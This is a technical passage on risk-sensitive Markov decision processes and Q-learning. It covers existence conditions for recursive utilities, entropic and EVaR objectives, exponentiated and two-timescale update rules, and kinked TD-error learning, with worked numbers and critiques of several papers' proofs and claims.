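K(s,s′) = P(s′|s) E[ g^(1−α) | s,s′ ]

Applying K n times gives the expectation of n-period growth to the power 1−α. In the long run this expectation grows or shrinks by a constant factor per period, the spectral radius r(K), which for a non-negative matrix is its largest eigenvalue. The test becomes

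Λ = γ r(K)^((1−1/ψ)/(1−α)) < 1

and with independent growth it reduces to the earlier formula. Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, prove that a single test value of this kind settles both questions exactly. If it fails, no solution exists. They also propose two ways to compute it when there is no closed form.

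Suppose log growth is either 0.05 or −0.01, which again gives a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two values are equally likely each period, independent of the past, risk-adjusted growth at α = 10 is 1.6 percent per period. If each growth rate persists with probability 0.9, the long-run average is unchanged but risk-adjusted growth drops to −0.01 percent. This raises Λ from 0.974 to 0.990 at γ = 0.99 and ψ = 0.5. Persistence has much the same effect as a large increase in α.

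When α = 1/ψ, the exponent on r(K) is 1 and the recursion for φ^p becomes

φ(s)^p = (1−γ) + E[ γg^p φ(s′)^p ]

This is ordinary expected discounting with a discount factor γg^p that varies with the state. Stachurski and Zhang (2020) develop a general theory of such problems in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*. The discount factor γ_t may exceed 1 in some states, provided that for some n the expected product of n successive discount factors is below 1 from every starting state. They call this condition eventual discounting and prove that it is equivalent to the matrix with entries γ(s)P(s′|s) having a spectral radius below 1. One application of the Bellman operator may then increase the distance between two functions, but some fixed number of applications shrinks it. With bounded rewards, the value function is still the unique bounded continuous solution of the Bellman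 equation, and value iteration and policy iteration both converge.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo, for example, use a discount factor that starts at 1.02, stays there each period with probability at most 0.82, and otherwise falls permanently below 1. The relevant eigenvalue is at most 1.02 × 0.82 ≈ 0.84, so the problem is well defined. It would no longer be well defined if the probability of staying at 1.02 were above about 0.98.

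Variation in the discount factor can do harm even if its average looks safe. If ln γ_t follows a first-order autoregression with mean μ, persistence ρ and shock size σ, the long-run discount factor is

exp( μ + σ²/(2(1−ρ)²) )

With μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.02, this is 0.970 at ρ = 0.90 and 1.006 at ρ = 0.94.

Stachurski and Zhang extend the condition to an Epstein–Zin saver with α and ψ above 1 who earns a gross return R_t on savings. For some n, the expected product of n terms γ_t^(1/p) R_t must be below 1 from every starting state, where 1/p is the exponent from the earlier discussion of the CES aggregator. The condition doesn't include risk aversion because the power certainty equivalent never exceeds the mean, so a bound on the mean suffices for every α. The condition may therefore be stricter than necessary.

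The elasticity ψ has a strong effect here. For a constant return R and a discount factor that fluctuates around b, the long-run factor is

R exp( (1/p) ln b + (1/p²) σ²/(2(1−ρ)²) )

As ψ falls towards 1, 1/p goes to infinity. The volatility term contains the square of 1/p, so it eventually outweighs the discounting term, however small the fluctuations are. De Groot and co-authors had found that the responses of a macroeconomic model to discount-factor shocks explode as ψ approaches 1. Stachurski and Zhang use the growth of the volatility term to explain this puzzle. They think the household's problem in that model is probably ill-defined.

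They also test the parameters of an asset-pricing model from Albuquerque et al. (2016), with ψ = 1.46. The shocks to the log discount factor have a standard deviation of only 0.0006 a period but a persistence of 0.991. The formula gives 1.017 with R = 1, and simulations with the model's own returns give 1.013, so the condition fails. The model may still have a solution, since Stachurski and Zhang show only that their Epstein–Zin condition is sufficient.

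### What happens without discounting

Many tasks, such as games or journeys to a goal, end on their own and have no natural discount factor. At γ = 1, the total reward of such a task can still have a finite mean, but its entropic value is finite only if θ is small enough.

Suppose each step costs 1 and the process ends with probability 0.1 after each step. The mean cost is 10. The chance of lasting exactly n steps is 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1), so the expected exponential cost is

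E[e^(θN)] = 0.1e^θ / (1 − 0.9e^θ)

provided 0.9e^θ < 1, and infinite otherwise. The limit is θ = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The chance of a very long run falls by 10 percent with each extra step, while the exponential penalty for it grows by a factor of e^θ. Converted back to units of cost, the agent treats the process as costing 13.4 at θ = 0.05, 30.3 at θ = 0.1 and 54.6 at θ = 0.105.

The common interpretation of the discount factor as the probability of continuing at each step holds for a risk-neutral agent but not for a risk-averse one. With a cost of 1 per step, discounting at γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of termination at each step both give an expected cost of 10. The discounted cost is certain, so it is worth −10 at any θ, whereas the undiscounted cost with random termination is worth −30.3 at θ = 0.1.

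The Bellman equation shows where the contraction goes. Writing q for the value of the process,

q = −1 − (1/θ) ln( 0.1 + 0.9e^(−θq) )

The slope of the right-hand side at the solution is 0.9e^θ, which also determines whether the value is finite. At θ = 0.1 the slope is 0.995, so value iteration close to the solution needs about 430 rounds to reduce the error tenfold, compared with 22 for a risk-neutral agent. The slope approaches 1 for very negative q, so no single contraction factor below 1 holds for all q. At θ = 0.105 the right-hand side lies just above q once q is low enough, so the iterates stop falling, but at θ = 0.106 it is below q everywhere and they go to minus infinity.

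*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément, 2024) studies undiscounted problems with known transition probabilities. The paper assumes that the MDP is transient, meaning every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state with zero reward. It shows that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, whatever the signs of the rewards, and gives algorithms based on value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. Because the recursive and static entropic objectives coincide at γ = 1, these algorithms optimise the entropic value of the total reward itself.

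### Q-learning for total reward

Su, Hau and colleagues' 2025 paper removes the need to know the transition probabilities. Its operator is the entropic Bellman operator without discounting, with a reward r that may depend on the next state (its β is θ here):

(Bq)(s,a) = M( r(s,a,s′) + max over a′ of q(s′,a′); θ )

If the optimal values are finite, they are the only fixed point of B. To estimate B from samples, Su and colleagues use the fact that the entropic certainty equivalent minimises an expected loss:

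M(X; θ) = argmin over y of E[ ℓ(X − y) ], where ℓ(z) = (e^(−θz) − 1)/θ + z

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives E[e^(−θ(X−y))] = 1, and solving for y gives the entropic formula. The derivative of the expected loss is a plain expectation, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. After a transition from s to s′, the algorithm computes the surprise z = r + max q(s′,a′) − q(s,a) and updates

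q(s,a) ← q(s,a) + η( 1 − e^(−θz) )

where η is the step size. For small θz the change is about ηθz, which is ordinary Q-learning with a step size of ηθ. Larger surprises have asymmetric effects. At θ = 0.1, a surprise of +10 raises the estimate by 0.63η, and a surprise of −10 lowers it by 1.72η. No good surprise can raise the estimate by more than η, but there is no limit on how far a bad one can lower it.

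B may not be a contraction, so the convergence proof relies on three weaker properties: B is monotone, it has a unique fixed point, and adding a constant to q never changes Bq by more than that constant. With a small enough step, the average update moves q part of the way towards Bq and inherits these properties. A theorem from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* then guarantees convergence if the estimates stay bounded. The agent must also keep visiting every state-action pair, and the step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

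The main difficulty is boundedness. The algorithm takes a lower and an upper limit for z. If a surprise falls outside them, it stops and returns minus infinity, because θ is probably too large for a finite value. The convergence theorem assumes that this never happens, but doesn't show that a finite problem will always stay within the limits.

The limits also determine how hard the loss is to minimise. Its curvature at z is θe^(−θz), so the ratio of its largest to smallest curvature grows exponentially with θ times the width of the allowed range. In the process that ends with probability 0.1, at θ = 0.1, limits wide enough to satisfy the paper's rule make this ratio more than 200,000. A step size that is safe for the worst surprises is then very small for good ones.

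Su and colleagues choose the limits by a heuristic. They first run the same algorithm with a tiny θ to estimate the mean return, record the range of returns, and use the θ/8 bound to estimate how low the values can go. The range is a weak point, because a process that ends at a random time may have no longest run and therefore no worst return. (The appendix prints the tiny θ as 1^(−10), which equals 1; presumably 10^(−10) is meant.)

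### From the entropic value to EVaR

The same paper also optimises entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which replaces a fixed θ with a level τ between 0 and 1:

EVaR(X) = sup over θ > 0 of { M(X; θ) − ln(1/τ)/θ }

A smaller level τ (α in the paper) makes the agent more cautious, and τ = 1 gives the mean. EVaR scales with its argument, so the unit of reward doesn't affect the agent's choices. It also remains finite in every transient MDP, because the supremum can use a θ small enough for the entropic value to exist. For the process with a 10 percent chance of ending, EVaR at τ = 0.2 is −38.4, with the supremum reached at θ ≈ 0.079.

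The algorithm runs Q-learning for a finite grid of θ values and keeps the policy with the highest result. The penalty ln(1/τ)/θ falls by δ, the desired precision, from each θ to the next larger one. The algorithm uses each observed transition to update the estimates for every θ, so a finer grid needs more computation but no more data. The smallest θ is 8δ divided by the squared range of returns. For returns spanning 3 units, τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the grid has about 180 values.

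Su and colleagues test the method on two small problems, cliff walking and gambler's ruin. In cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 2. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.91 and in each of the other three with probability 0.03. Falling off the cliff brings a penalty of between 0.5 and 0.9 and sends the agent back to a fixed cell. At τ = 0.2, the gap between the learned EVaR and the value from linear programming shrinks to about zero after roughly 20,000 samples on both problems. Across six random seeds on the cliff problem, the learned EVaR has a standard deviation of 0.015.

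The comparison between risk levels is harder to accept. Su and colleagues simulate 48,000 episodes of each of two learned policies. The policy for τ = 0.2 has a mean return of 1.92, with returns between 0 and 2. The policy for τ = 0.6, which should be less cautious, has a mean of −0.074, with returns between −1 and 2. They take this as evidence that a lower τ keeps the agent away from the cliff. But EVaR never exceeds the mean, so the second policy's EVaR is at most −0.074 at every level, while a policy whose returns are all positive has a positive EVaR at every level. The policy for τ = 0.2 therefore has the higher EVaR at τ = 0.6 as well. Either the paper misreports the figures or the policy it calls optimal for τ = 0.6 is far from optimal. The match with linear programming doesn't settle which, because Su and colleagues report it only for τ = 0.2.

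The method stores a separate value for every state-action pair and θ, and the convergence proof covers only that case. Su and colleagues expect the update to work with neural networks too, because it is a gradient step on a differentiable loss. They say that choosing the limits is a main obstacle in practice. The algorithm can reject a problem that has a solution if the limits are too narrow, and it takes longer to detect that θ is too large if they are too wide.

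## How can an agent learn the values from single observed transitions?

An agent can learn entropic values from single transitions if it averages exponentiated values and then takes the logarithm. If it applies the certainty equivalent to each sample before averaging, it learns risk-neutral values. Two algorithms by Thoppe and colleagues average first and converge to the recursive entropic values, although the convergence proofs need a condition that the paper omits. A similar update exists for the Epstein–Zin recursion, but it seems to have no published convergence proof except in special cases.

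### Why the obvious update fails

Suppose the agent moves from s to s′, and let V be the largest Q(s′,a′) over the next actions. The obvious change to Q-learning is to replace V in the update by its entropic certainty equivalent. But the certainty equivalent of a single sample is the sample itself, as the first section showed, so the target still averages to the risk-neutral one:

E[ u − (γ/θ) ln exp(−θV) ] = u + γE[V]

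The parameter θ has dropped out, so the update is ordinary Q-learning and converges to the risk-neutral values.

Using several next states per update reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. For the fair coin between 1 and 2 at θ = 1, the correct value is 1.380, and the estimate averages 1.500 with one flip, 1.440 with two and 1.409 with four. Doubling the number of flips roughly halves the bias.

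The difficulty is milder in continuous time, where *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (Jia, 2026) replaces the exponential with a penalty on the accumulated squared changes in the value along the path.

### Learning the exponentiated value

The operator F from the section on value iteration has its expectation on the outside. It acts on x(s,a) = exp(−(θ/γ)Q(s,a)), and a single transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. Thoppe and colleagues therefore use the update

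x(s,a) ← x(s,a) + η [ exp(−(θ/γ)u(s,a)) (min over a′ of x(s′,a′))^γ − x(s,a) ]

where η is the step size. The agent prefers actions with a low x, and recovers the value with Q = −(γ/θ) ln x. Thoppe and colleagues call this the one-timescale algorithm.

Rewriting the update in terms of Q shows how it differs from ordinary Q-learning:

Q ← −(γ/θ) ln[ (1−η) exp(−(θ/γ)Q) + η exp(−(θ/γ)(u + γV)) ]

The updated Q-value is the entropic certainty equivalent of a gamble that yields the old estimate with probability 1−η and the new sample, u + γV, with probability η. Ordinary Q-learning uses the gamble's mean instead.

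Thoppe and colleagues also consider a multiplicative update, x ← x^(1−η) · sample^η, but reject it because the average of a logarithm isn't the logarithm of an average. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the update into exactly ordinary Q-learning, so θ drops out again. The update had looked natural because F is a contraction in logarithms.

The additive update is unbiased but can be very noisy. In the safe-or-risky problem, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, suppose the agent already knows the values of the trap and of playing safe. Each risky action then gives a sample of 0.895 if the agent escapes the trap and about 19,700 if it falls in. The mean is 198, which corresponds to the correct value of −47.59, but the standard deviation is almost ten times the mean. Averaging about 9,800 tries gives a standard error of 10 percent in x, or 0.9 units of reward in Q.

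With a constant step size, the estimate keeps fluctuating. If the risky action has an estimate of 1 and η is 0.1, one fall lowers the estimate to −68.3, whereas ordinary Q-learning would lower it to −8. Each try without a fall then raises it by about 0.95, and after 100 consecutive tries without a fall it is back at about 0.5. The step sizes have to shrink for these swings to stop.

### A working example

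QuantEcon's *Risk-Sensitive Inventory Management via Q-Learning* derives the same update and runs it on a shop that holds up to 20 units of stock. Each period the shop sells what it can to random demand and chooses how much to order, paying 0.2 per unit and a fixed 0.8 per order. The discount factor is 0.98. (QuantEcon's β is γ here, and its γ is θ/γ, so its setting of 1 means θ = 0.98.)

Profit depends on demand, which the shop doesn't know when it orders. The update therefore uses the observed profit in place of u(s,a), so the certainty equivalent accounts for risk in the reward as well as in the next state.

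Q-learning agents often start with optimistic estimates so that untried actions look attractive and the agents explore them. Here, an optimistic estimate is an x below its true value. The true values are between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, and QuantEcon starts every entry at 10⁻⁹.

After 10,000 steps, the learned ordering policy is erratic. After a million, it still differs noticeably from the optimal policy, but by 5 million the simulated stock levels are nearly indistinguishable from those under that policy. When the demand probabilities are known, value iteration solves the same problem in 600 rounds.

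With rewards up to 1 in size, θ = 1 and γ = 0.999, x can reach about e^1001, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic. QuantEcon's value iteration avoids the overflow by subtracting the largest exponent before exponentiating. A learner can do the same if it stores Q and uses the second form of the update.

### Why the exponentiated update converges

Thoppe and colleagues prove that x converges to the fixed point x* with probability 1 under these conditions:

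- Every starting estimate lies between e^(−B) and e^B, where B = θ max|u| / (γ(1−γ)).
- The step sizes lie between 0 and 1, and have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.
- For any fixed x, the state-action pairs that the agent visits form a Markov chain that forgets its starting point at a uniform geometric rate.
- The transition probabilities of that chain vary continuously with x.

The continuity condition excludes the common rule of usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally taking a random one, because a tiny change in x can switch which action looks best. QuantEcon's run uses that rule, so the theorem doesn't cover that run. Choosing actions with probabilities that change smoothly with x would satisfy the condition.

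The theorem's conditions as printed are not enough to guarantee correct estimates, as the safe-or-risky problem shows. If the agent chooses between the two actions at random, it falls into the trap after 200 steps on average and stays there forever. The chain's distribution converges at a geometric rate to the same limit from any starting point, as the theorem requires, because the chain always ends in the trap. But the agent tries the risky action only about 100 times before it is trapped, and its estimate for that action then stops changing, usually at a wrong value.

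The proof assumes without justification that the agent spends a positive long-run share of its time on every state-action pair. Adding that as a condition repairs the theorem. In problems with traps, the agent can meet this condition only if someone restarts it from other states.

The proof itself relies on ratios. Suppose that every estimate is between m and M times its true value, with m below 1 and M above 1. F is monotone and satisfies F(cx) = c^γ F(x), so

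m^γ x* ≤ F(x) ≤ M^γ x*

Raising m and M to the power γ moves both closer to 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, a lowest ratio of 0.01 becomes 0.0158. The average update therefore pushes the lowest ratio up and the highest down until both reach 1. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the random errors average out and the estimates follow this average motion.

The proof never uses the false part of the paper's Theorem 2.2.

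### How fast the exponentiated update learns

Thoppe and colleagues prove a convergence rate for this algorithm only when it has a single number to learn. An MDP with one state and one action has no randomness in their model, so they add artificial noise to the update. The expected relative error after n updates then falls as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

The proof of this rate uses step sizes that depend on x*, which the learner doesn't know. These step sizes start above 1 whenever γ is above ½, and the proof assumes, without showing it, that the estimates stay within their range.

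They don't extend the rate to a full table because F isn't an ordinary contraction in x. The ratio inequality offers a way around this problem. Measure each error as a fraction of the true value, and let m be the lowest ratio that the permitted range allows. One exact update then multiplies the largest such error by at most

(1−m^γ) / (1−m)

This factor is always below 1, so in this measure F always brings a point closer to x*, even though it can push two other points apart. Standard convergence proofs for Q-learning need only that F brings points closer to x*. The rate for a single number relies on the same factor, so a rate for the full table seems provable too.

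Such a rate might still be a poor guide to practical learning times. The factor is 0.994 for m = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. In the safe-or-risky problem, m = e^(−22.2) over the full range the theorem allows, so the factor is about two billionths below 1.

### Tracking the average on a faster timescale

Thoppe and colleagues' other algorithm keeps Q on its usual scale and stores a second table, g, for the expectation inside the logarithm. After each transition it updates g for the pair (s,a) it has just visited, and then moves every entry of Q towards the value that g implies:

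g(s,a) ← g(s,a) + ζ [ exp(−(θ/γ)u(s,a) − θV) − g(s,a) ]

Q ← Q + η [ −(γ/θ) ln g − Q ]

If Q were fixed, g would converge to the exact expectation, and −(γ/θ) ln g would equal TQ, the result of one round of value iteration. But Q changes while the agent learns, so g includes samples computed from outdated Q-values. The algorithm therefore shrinks η faster than ζ, so that η/ζ goes to zero. Q then changes slowly enough for g to stay close to the expectation for the current Q, and Q approximately follows exact value iteration, with a small error.

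The convergence theorem has nearly the same conditions as before, but they now apply to two sequences of step sizes. It also has the same gap concerning pairs that the agent stops visiting. The proof is easier because T is a sup-norm contraction with factor γ.

The same contraction gives a convergence rate for the whole table. For this result, Thoppe and colleagues draw each state-action pair independently from a fixed distribution that gives every pair a positive probability, which requires a generative model. They set ζ = (n+1)^(−β) and let η shrink with a larger exponent, with both exponents between ½ and 1. The expected sup-norm error in Q is then O(n^(−β/2)). (β here is only a step-size exponent.)

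Reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,150 times as much data with β = 0.6 and about 170 times as much with β = 0.9. At the best possible rate, n^(−1/2), it would take 100 times as much.

A β close to 1 requires an even larger exponent for η, so the influence of Q's starting values fades slowly. With γ = 0.9 and a million updates, the part of the bound that comes from the starting values is negligible if η has exponent 0.7, but is still 10 percent of the largest possible value if the exponent is 0.9. The other constants in the bound also grow without limit as β approaches 1.

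The bound depends on risk aversion through the factor exp(3θ max|u| / (γ(1−γ))). This factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for the safe-or-risky problem, so the theorem shows how the error shrinks, but the bound is too large to give a usable estimate of how much data the agent needs.

### Drawing several next states

If a simulator can return many next states for the same state and action, the learner can remove all the bias from a batch estimate. *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs* (Wang and Delage, 2025) does this with multilevel Monte Carlo, which estimates the bias at a random level of precision and subtracts it.

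At each update, the method draws a whole number N ≥ 0 with probability r(1−r)^N, where r is a setting between 0 and 1. It then draws 2^(N+1) next states and computes

M̂(first draw) + [ M̂(all draws) − ½M̂(odd draws) − ½M̂(even draws) ] / ( r(1−r)^N )

where M̂ is the certainty equivalent of the sampled values. For a given N, the bracket's average is the change in the batch estimate when the batch doubles from 2^N to 2^(N+1). Dividing by the probability of N compensates for how rarely the method uses that level. For the coin, the average estimate therefore starts at 1.500, and the successive levels contribute −0.060, −0.031 and so on, which brings the total to 1.380.

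Choosing r is difficult in general. Wang and Delage prove that the estimator has finite variance for r below ½, but the expected number of draws is then infinite. For r above ½, the expected number is 2r/(2r−1), which is an average of six draws per update at r = 0.6.

If the values are bounded, the entropic form allows a better choice of r. It is a smooth function of an average, so the errors of the odd and even halves largely cancel, and the typical size of the bracket shrinks by a factor of 2 with each level. Wang and Delage's general bound shrinks only by a factor of √2 per level. The faster decrease makes the variance finite for any r below ¾, so any r between ½ and ¾ gives both finite variance and a finite expected number of draws.

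Their experiments fit this range. They ran 1,000 iterations on a random MDP with three states and three actions, and repeated this 100 times for each r. The true optimal risk is 0.2968:

| r | Average draws per run | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 202,616 | 0.2956 | 0.0159 |
| 0.60 | 52,501 | 0.2974 | 0.0164 |
| 0.65 | 39,152 | 0.2963 | 0.0157 |
| 0.75 | 26,955 | 0.3002 | 0.0210 |
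| 0.90 | 20,257 | 0.2902 | 0.0326 |

Multiplying the variance by the number of draws gives a rough measure of the total sampling needed for a given precision. By that measure, 0.65 is the best setting that Wang and Delage tested, and 0.49 needs about five times as much sampling.

They work with long-run average cost instead of discounted reward. Under some technical conditions, their convergence theorem covers any risk measure that has an unbiased estimator with controlled variance. They verify the conditions for optimized certainty equivalents whose loss function has a slope between two positive constants, which excludes the entropic form and CVaR. The main experiments support the sampling method for other risk measures but don't test it on the entropic form.

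In another comparison, on an MDP with ten states and five actions, the multilevel method and a simpler rule each had about 6,000 draws per state-action pair. The simpler rule, which passes each prediction error through a loss function, converged faster and with less variance, although Wang and Delage have no convergence proof for it. It can also learn from a single stream of experience, while the multilevel method must draw repeatedly from the same state and action. Wang and Delage solve the paper's three applied problems, on machine replacement, reservoirs and inventory, with known transition probabilities, so these problems don't test either learning method.

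A learner can also count how often each transition occurs, use the frequencies as estimated probabilities, and run value iteration on the resulting model. This plug-in method has the same bias as the batch estimates, but the bias goes to zero as the counts grow. It stores a count for every observed combination of state, action and next state, while the exponentiated update stores one number per state-action pair. But each round of value iteration reuses all the data.

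The plug-in method can't account for a bad outcome that hasn't occurred yet. In the safe-or-risky problem, 37 percent of agents that try the risky action 100 times never see the trap, so their estimated models give it probability zero. The exponentiated update has the same weakness, since it also learns only from observed transitions.

### Were these the first such algorithms?

Thoppe and colleagues present their methods as the first Q-learning-style algorithms for exponential utility in discounted MDPs. The older *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (Borkar, 2002) is compatible with that claim. According to Wang and Delage, Borkar's algorithm learns entropic policies for long-run average cost from an equation in which the costs multiply. Without discounting, this equation has no exponent γ. Fei and colleagues used an exponential Bellman equation in 2021 for finite-horizon problems, and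 the 2025 algorithm by Su, Hau and colleagues, described in the previous section, is for undiscounted total reward.

Two earlier works come closer. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that learns a transformed value, the Z-function, because the transformation removes the logarithm around the expectation. Their method repeatedly fits the Z-function to a fixed data set instead of updating it after each transition, so it isn't Q-learning in the usual sense. But its existence contradicts the statement in Thoppe and colleagues' abstract that the field lacks principled value-based algorithms for this problem.

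Shen and colleagues introduced a Q-learning rule for discounted MDPs in 2014, in *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*. According to Wang and Delage, it applies to utility-based shortfall measures, a family that includes the entropic form. It passes the prediction error δ = u + γV − Q through a utility function. For small η, the exponentiated update does almost the same thing, because it changes Q by about

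η (γ/θ) ( 1 − exp(−(θ/γ)δ) )

So the claim to be first is too broad. The new contributions appear to be the convergence proof for the exponentiated update and the two-timescale method with its rate. QuantEcon's lecture also uses the exponentiated update, but it has no publication date or convergence proof, so it doesn't show who had the idea first.

### The same idea for Epstein–Zin

The power certainty equivalent has the same single-sample problem, since (V^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)) = V. The remedy is again to store the expectation before applying the outer function. Define

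z(s,a) = E[ v(s′)^(1−α) ]

The agent can recover v from z through the CES aggregator, with p = 1 − 1/ψ as before:

v(s) = max over a of [ (1−γ)u(s,a)^p + γ z(s,a)^(p/(1−α)) ]^(1/p)

After each transition, it computes v(s′) from the current z and updates

z(s,a) ← z(s,a) + η [ v(s′)^(1−α) − z(s,a) ]

For a fixed v, a single transition gives an unbiased sample of the expectation.

This update uses the reward for every action in s′, including those the agent doesn't take, whereas the exponentiated update uses only the reward the agent has just received. If rewards are fixed for each state and action, the agent can record them as it explores, but it has to guess the reward for any action it hasn't yet tried in s′.

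Existing theorems guarantee convergence in two special cases. When α = 1/ψ, ordinary Q-learning converges when applied to v^(1−α). When ψ = 1 and α is above 1, the recursion is entropic in ln v, so Thoppe and colleagues' algorithms apply directly, subject to the missing condition on visits.

For other parameters, the ratio argument gives the core of a proof. Suppose all rewards lie between two positive constants b₀ and b₁, and every z starts between b₀^(1−α) and b₁^(1−α). With step sizes up to 1, later estimates stay in that range because each is an average of two numbers within it. If the estimates are between m and M times their true values, where m < 1 < M, an exact update brings them between m^λ and M^λ times those values, where λ is the largest share of the future in the current value. This is the same argument as for F, with λ in place of γ.

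Higher risk aversion α slows the guaranteed convergence, even though λ doesn't depend on α. For rewards from 1 to 2, γ = 0.95 and ψ = 2, λ is 0.964. One exact update is guaranteed to leave at most 97.5% of the largest relative error at α = 2, but at most 99.95% at α = 10, because a higher α widens the range of possible z.

A complete proof would have to combine this bound with conditions on the noise and on how often the agent visits each pair, and deal with rewards the agent hasn't yet observed. Zero rewards are a harder obstacle because if α is above 1 and a next state has zero value, v(s′)^(1−α) is infinite, and a single such sample ruins the estimate. If consumption grows without limit, the range for z no longer holds, and the agent would have to learn value relative to current consumption.

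A brief search of preprints found no published convergence guarantee for model-free learning with general Epstein–Zin preferences, but it may have missed one. The closest practical method is by Peng and Guo, who train separate neural networks for the value, the policy, and the certainty equivalent as a function of state and action. Their method needs a simulator for the next state but not a formula for the transition probabilities. They point out that training a neural network doesn't guarantee the best solution, so they compare their results with exact solutions where these exist and measure how closely the learned functions satisfy the Bellman equation on new simulated states.

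## What does an agent learn if it weighs good and bad surprises differently?

An agent that reacts more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones learns a certainty equivalent below the mean. If its reaction depends only on how good or bad the surprise is, Q-learning can find this certainty equivalent from single transitions. An exponential reaction gives exactly the entropic recursion. The Epstein–Zin recursion needs a more general rule with weaker convergence guarantees.

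### Where the estimates settle

Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error δ = u + γV − Q(s,a), where V is the largest Q-value in the next state. The modified rule first passes the error through an increasing function f with f(0) = 0:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η f(δ)

With shrinking steps, the estimates settle where the average change is zero, E[f(δ)] = 0. This condition defines a certainty equivalent. For a gamble X, let M_f(X) be the number m that solves

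E[f(X − m)] = 0

The fixed point is then Q = u + M_f(γV). A single transition gives an unbiased update because the expectation is outside f.

M_f is monotone, and adding a constant to X adds the same constant to m. The general contraction proof therefore applies, so value iteration with M_f converges with factor γ.

The usual certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(X)]), is the lowest sure payment for which the agent would sell the gamble. M_f(X) is the highest price the agent would pay for it, because subtracting that price from every outcome leaves the agent indifferent between buying and not buying. The two prices agree for all gambles only if the function is linear or exponential.

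Suppose f weights losses twice as much as gains, so f(x) = x for gains and 2x for losses. For the fair coin between 1 and 2, the resting point solves

½(2 − m) + ½ × 2(1 − m) = 0

so m = 4/3, or about 1.333, compared with a mean of 1.5. Using the same kinked function as U in U⁻¹(E[U(X)]) would give 1.5, because both outcomes are positive and the kink is at zero. In the learning rule, the kink moves with the estimate, so it always lies between the two outcomes.

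To recover the entropic recursion with risk aversion θ, take f(x) = 1 − exp(−(θ/γ)x). Without discounting, this is the function in the total-reward update of Su, Hau and colleagues. The table sets the kinked rule beside the certainty equivalents from the first section:

| Certainty equivalent | Coin 1 or 2 | Add 10 to both | Multiply both by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.500 | 11.500 | 15.00 |
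| Losses weighted double | 1.333 | 11.333 | 13.33 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 1.380 | 11.380 | 10.69 |
| Power, α = 2 | 1.333 | 11.478 | 13.33 |

Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the kinked rule's value, and multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies the value by that constant. A given loss weight therefore means the same in any unit of reward. The rule's distortion of probabilities is also limited, because doubling the weight on losses doubles their odds relative to gains, however large the losses are. In the safe-or-risky problem at γ = 0.9, doubling the weight raises the effective chance of the trap from 1 percent to 1.98 percent and gives the risky action a value of −0.78. The entropic agent with θ = 0.1 raised that chance to 99.6 percent and valued the action at −47.59. Both agents choose the safe action, and the kinked agent does so for any loss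 weight above about 1.11.

### When the learning converges

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) introduced the kinked rule in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on an artificial stock market. The rule multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad surprises by 1 + κ, so κ = ⅓ makes bad surprises count twice as much as good ones. (This κ is unrelated to the earlier θ/(1−γ).) A κ of zero gives ordinary Q-learning, and the policy approaches the worst-case optimum as κ approaches 1. At exactly 1, good surprises have no effect, so any estimate at or below the worst outcome stays unchanged.

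Mihatsch and Neuneier published a fuller treatment in 2002, with a convergence proof for this kinked function. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) extends the result to any increasing f whose slope stays between two positive constants, c and C. Q-learning then converges with probability 1 under the usual step-size conditions, provided the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair.

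The proof examines the average update, Q + ηE[f(δ)], with a fixed η of at most 1/C. For two tables of estimates that differ by at most d, each difference in f(δ) equals the difference in δ times some slope between c and C. The part that comes from the next state has a factor of γ, and the part that comes from the current estimate pulls the tables together. One average update therefore leaves a difference of at most

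( 1 − η(1−γ)c ) d

With the largest allowed η and Mihatsch and Neuneier's weights, the contraction factor is

1 − (1−γ)(1−|κ|)/(1+|κ|)

At γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.95 if losses count double and about 0.9995 if κ = 0.99. Reducing the error tenfold takes 45 average updates in the first case and about 4,600 in the second, compared with 22 rounds of exact value iteration in both. The loss weight doesn't slow value iteration, but it can slow learning because the step size has to be small enough for the steepest part of f, which makes the updates small where f is flattest.

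The exponential f violates the slope condition because its slope ranges from zero to infinity. Shen and colleagues therefore replace f with straight lines outside a bounded interval. If rewards are at most R in size, no error at the solution exceeds 2R/(1−γ), so changing f beyond that range makes the convergence theorem apply without changing the solution.

This gives a convergent Q-learning algorithm for the recursive entropic objective, but the guaranteed contraction factor is poor. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is about 0.9988 at θ = 0.1 and about 1 − 5 × 10⁻²¹ at θ = 1.

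(Shen and colleagues write the entropic case as exp(λx), with negative λ for risk aversion. That function is decreasing, so a risk-averse learner needs the increasing version above. Their expansion for small λ also omits a factor of ½ on the variance.)

### A test on human investors

Shen and colleagues also used the rule to model people. Thirty healthy young adults played 80 rounds of an investment game, with three decisions per round. At each decision they put 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros into a fictitious stock and then saw their gain or loss. The game had seven states with different distributions of price changes, and the amount invested determined the next state.

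In this game, the path of investing 2 or 3 euros every time had an expected return of 90 per round, while the more cautious path of investing 0 or 1 every time led to an average loss of 9.75. Over the last 60 decisions, 17 subjects mainly followed the higher-investment path, 6 mainly followed the cautious one, and 7 had no clear preference.

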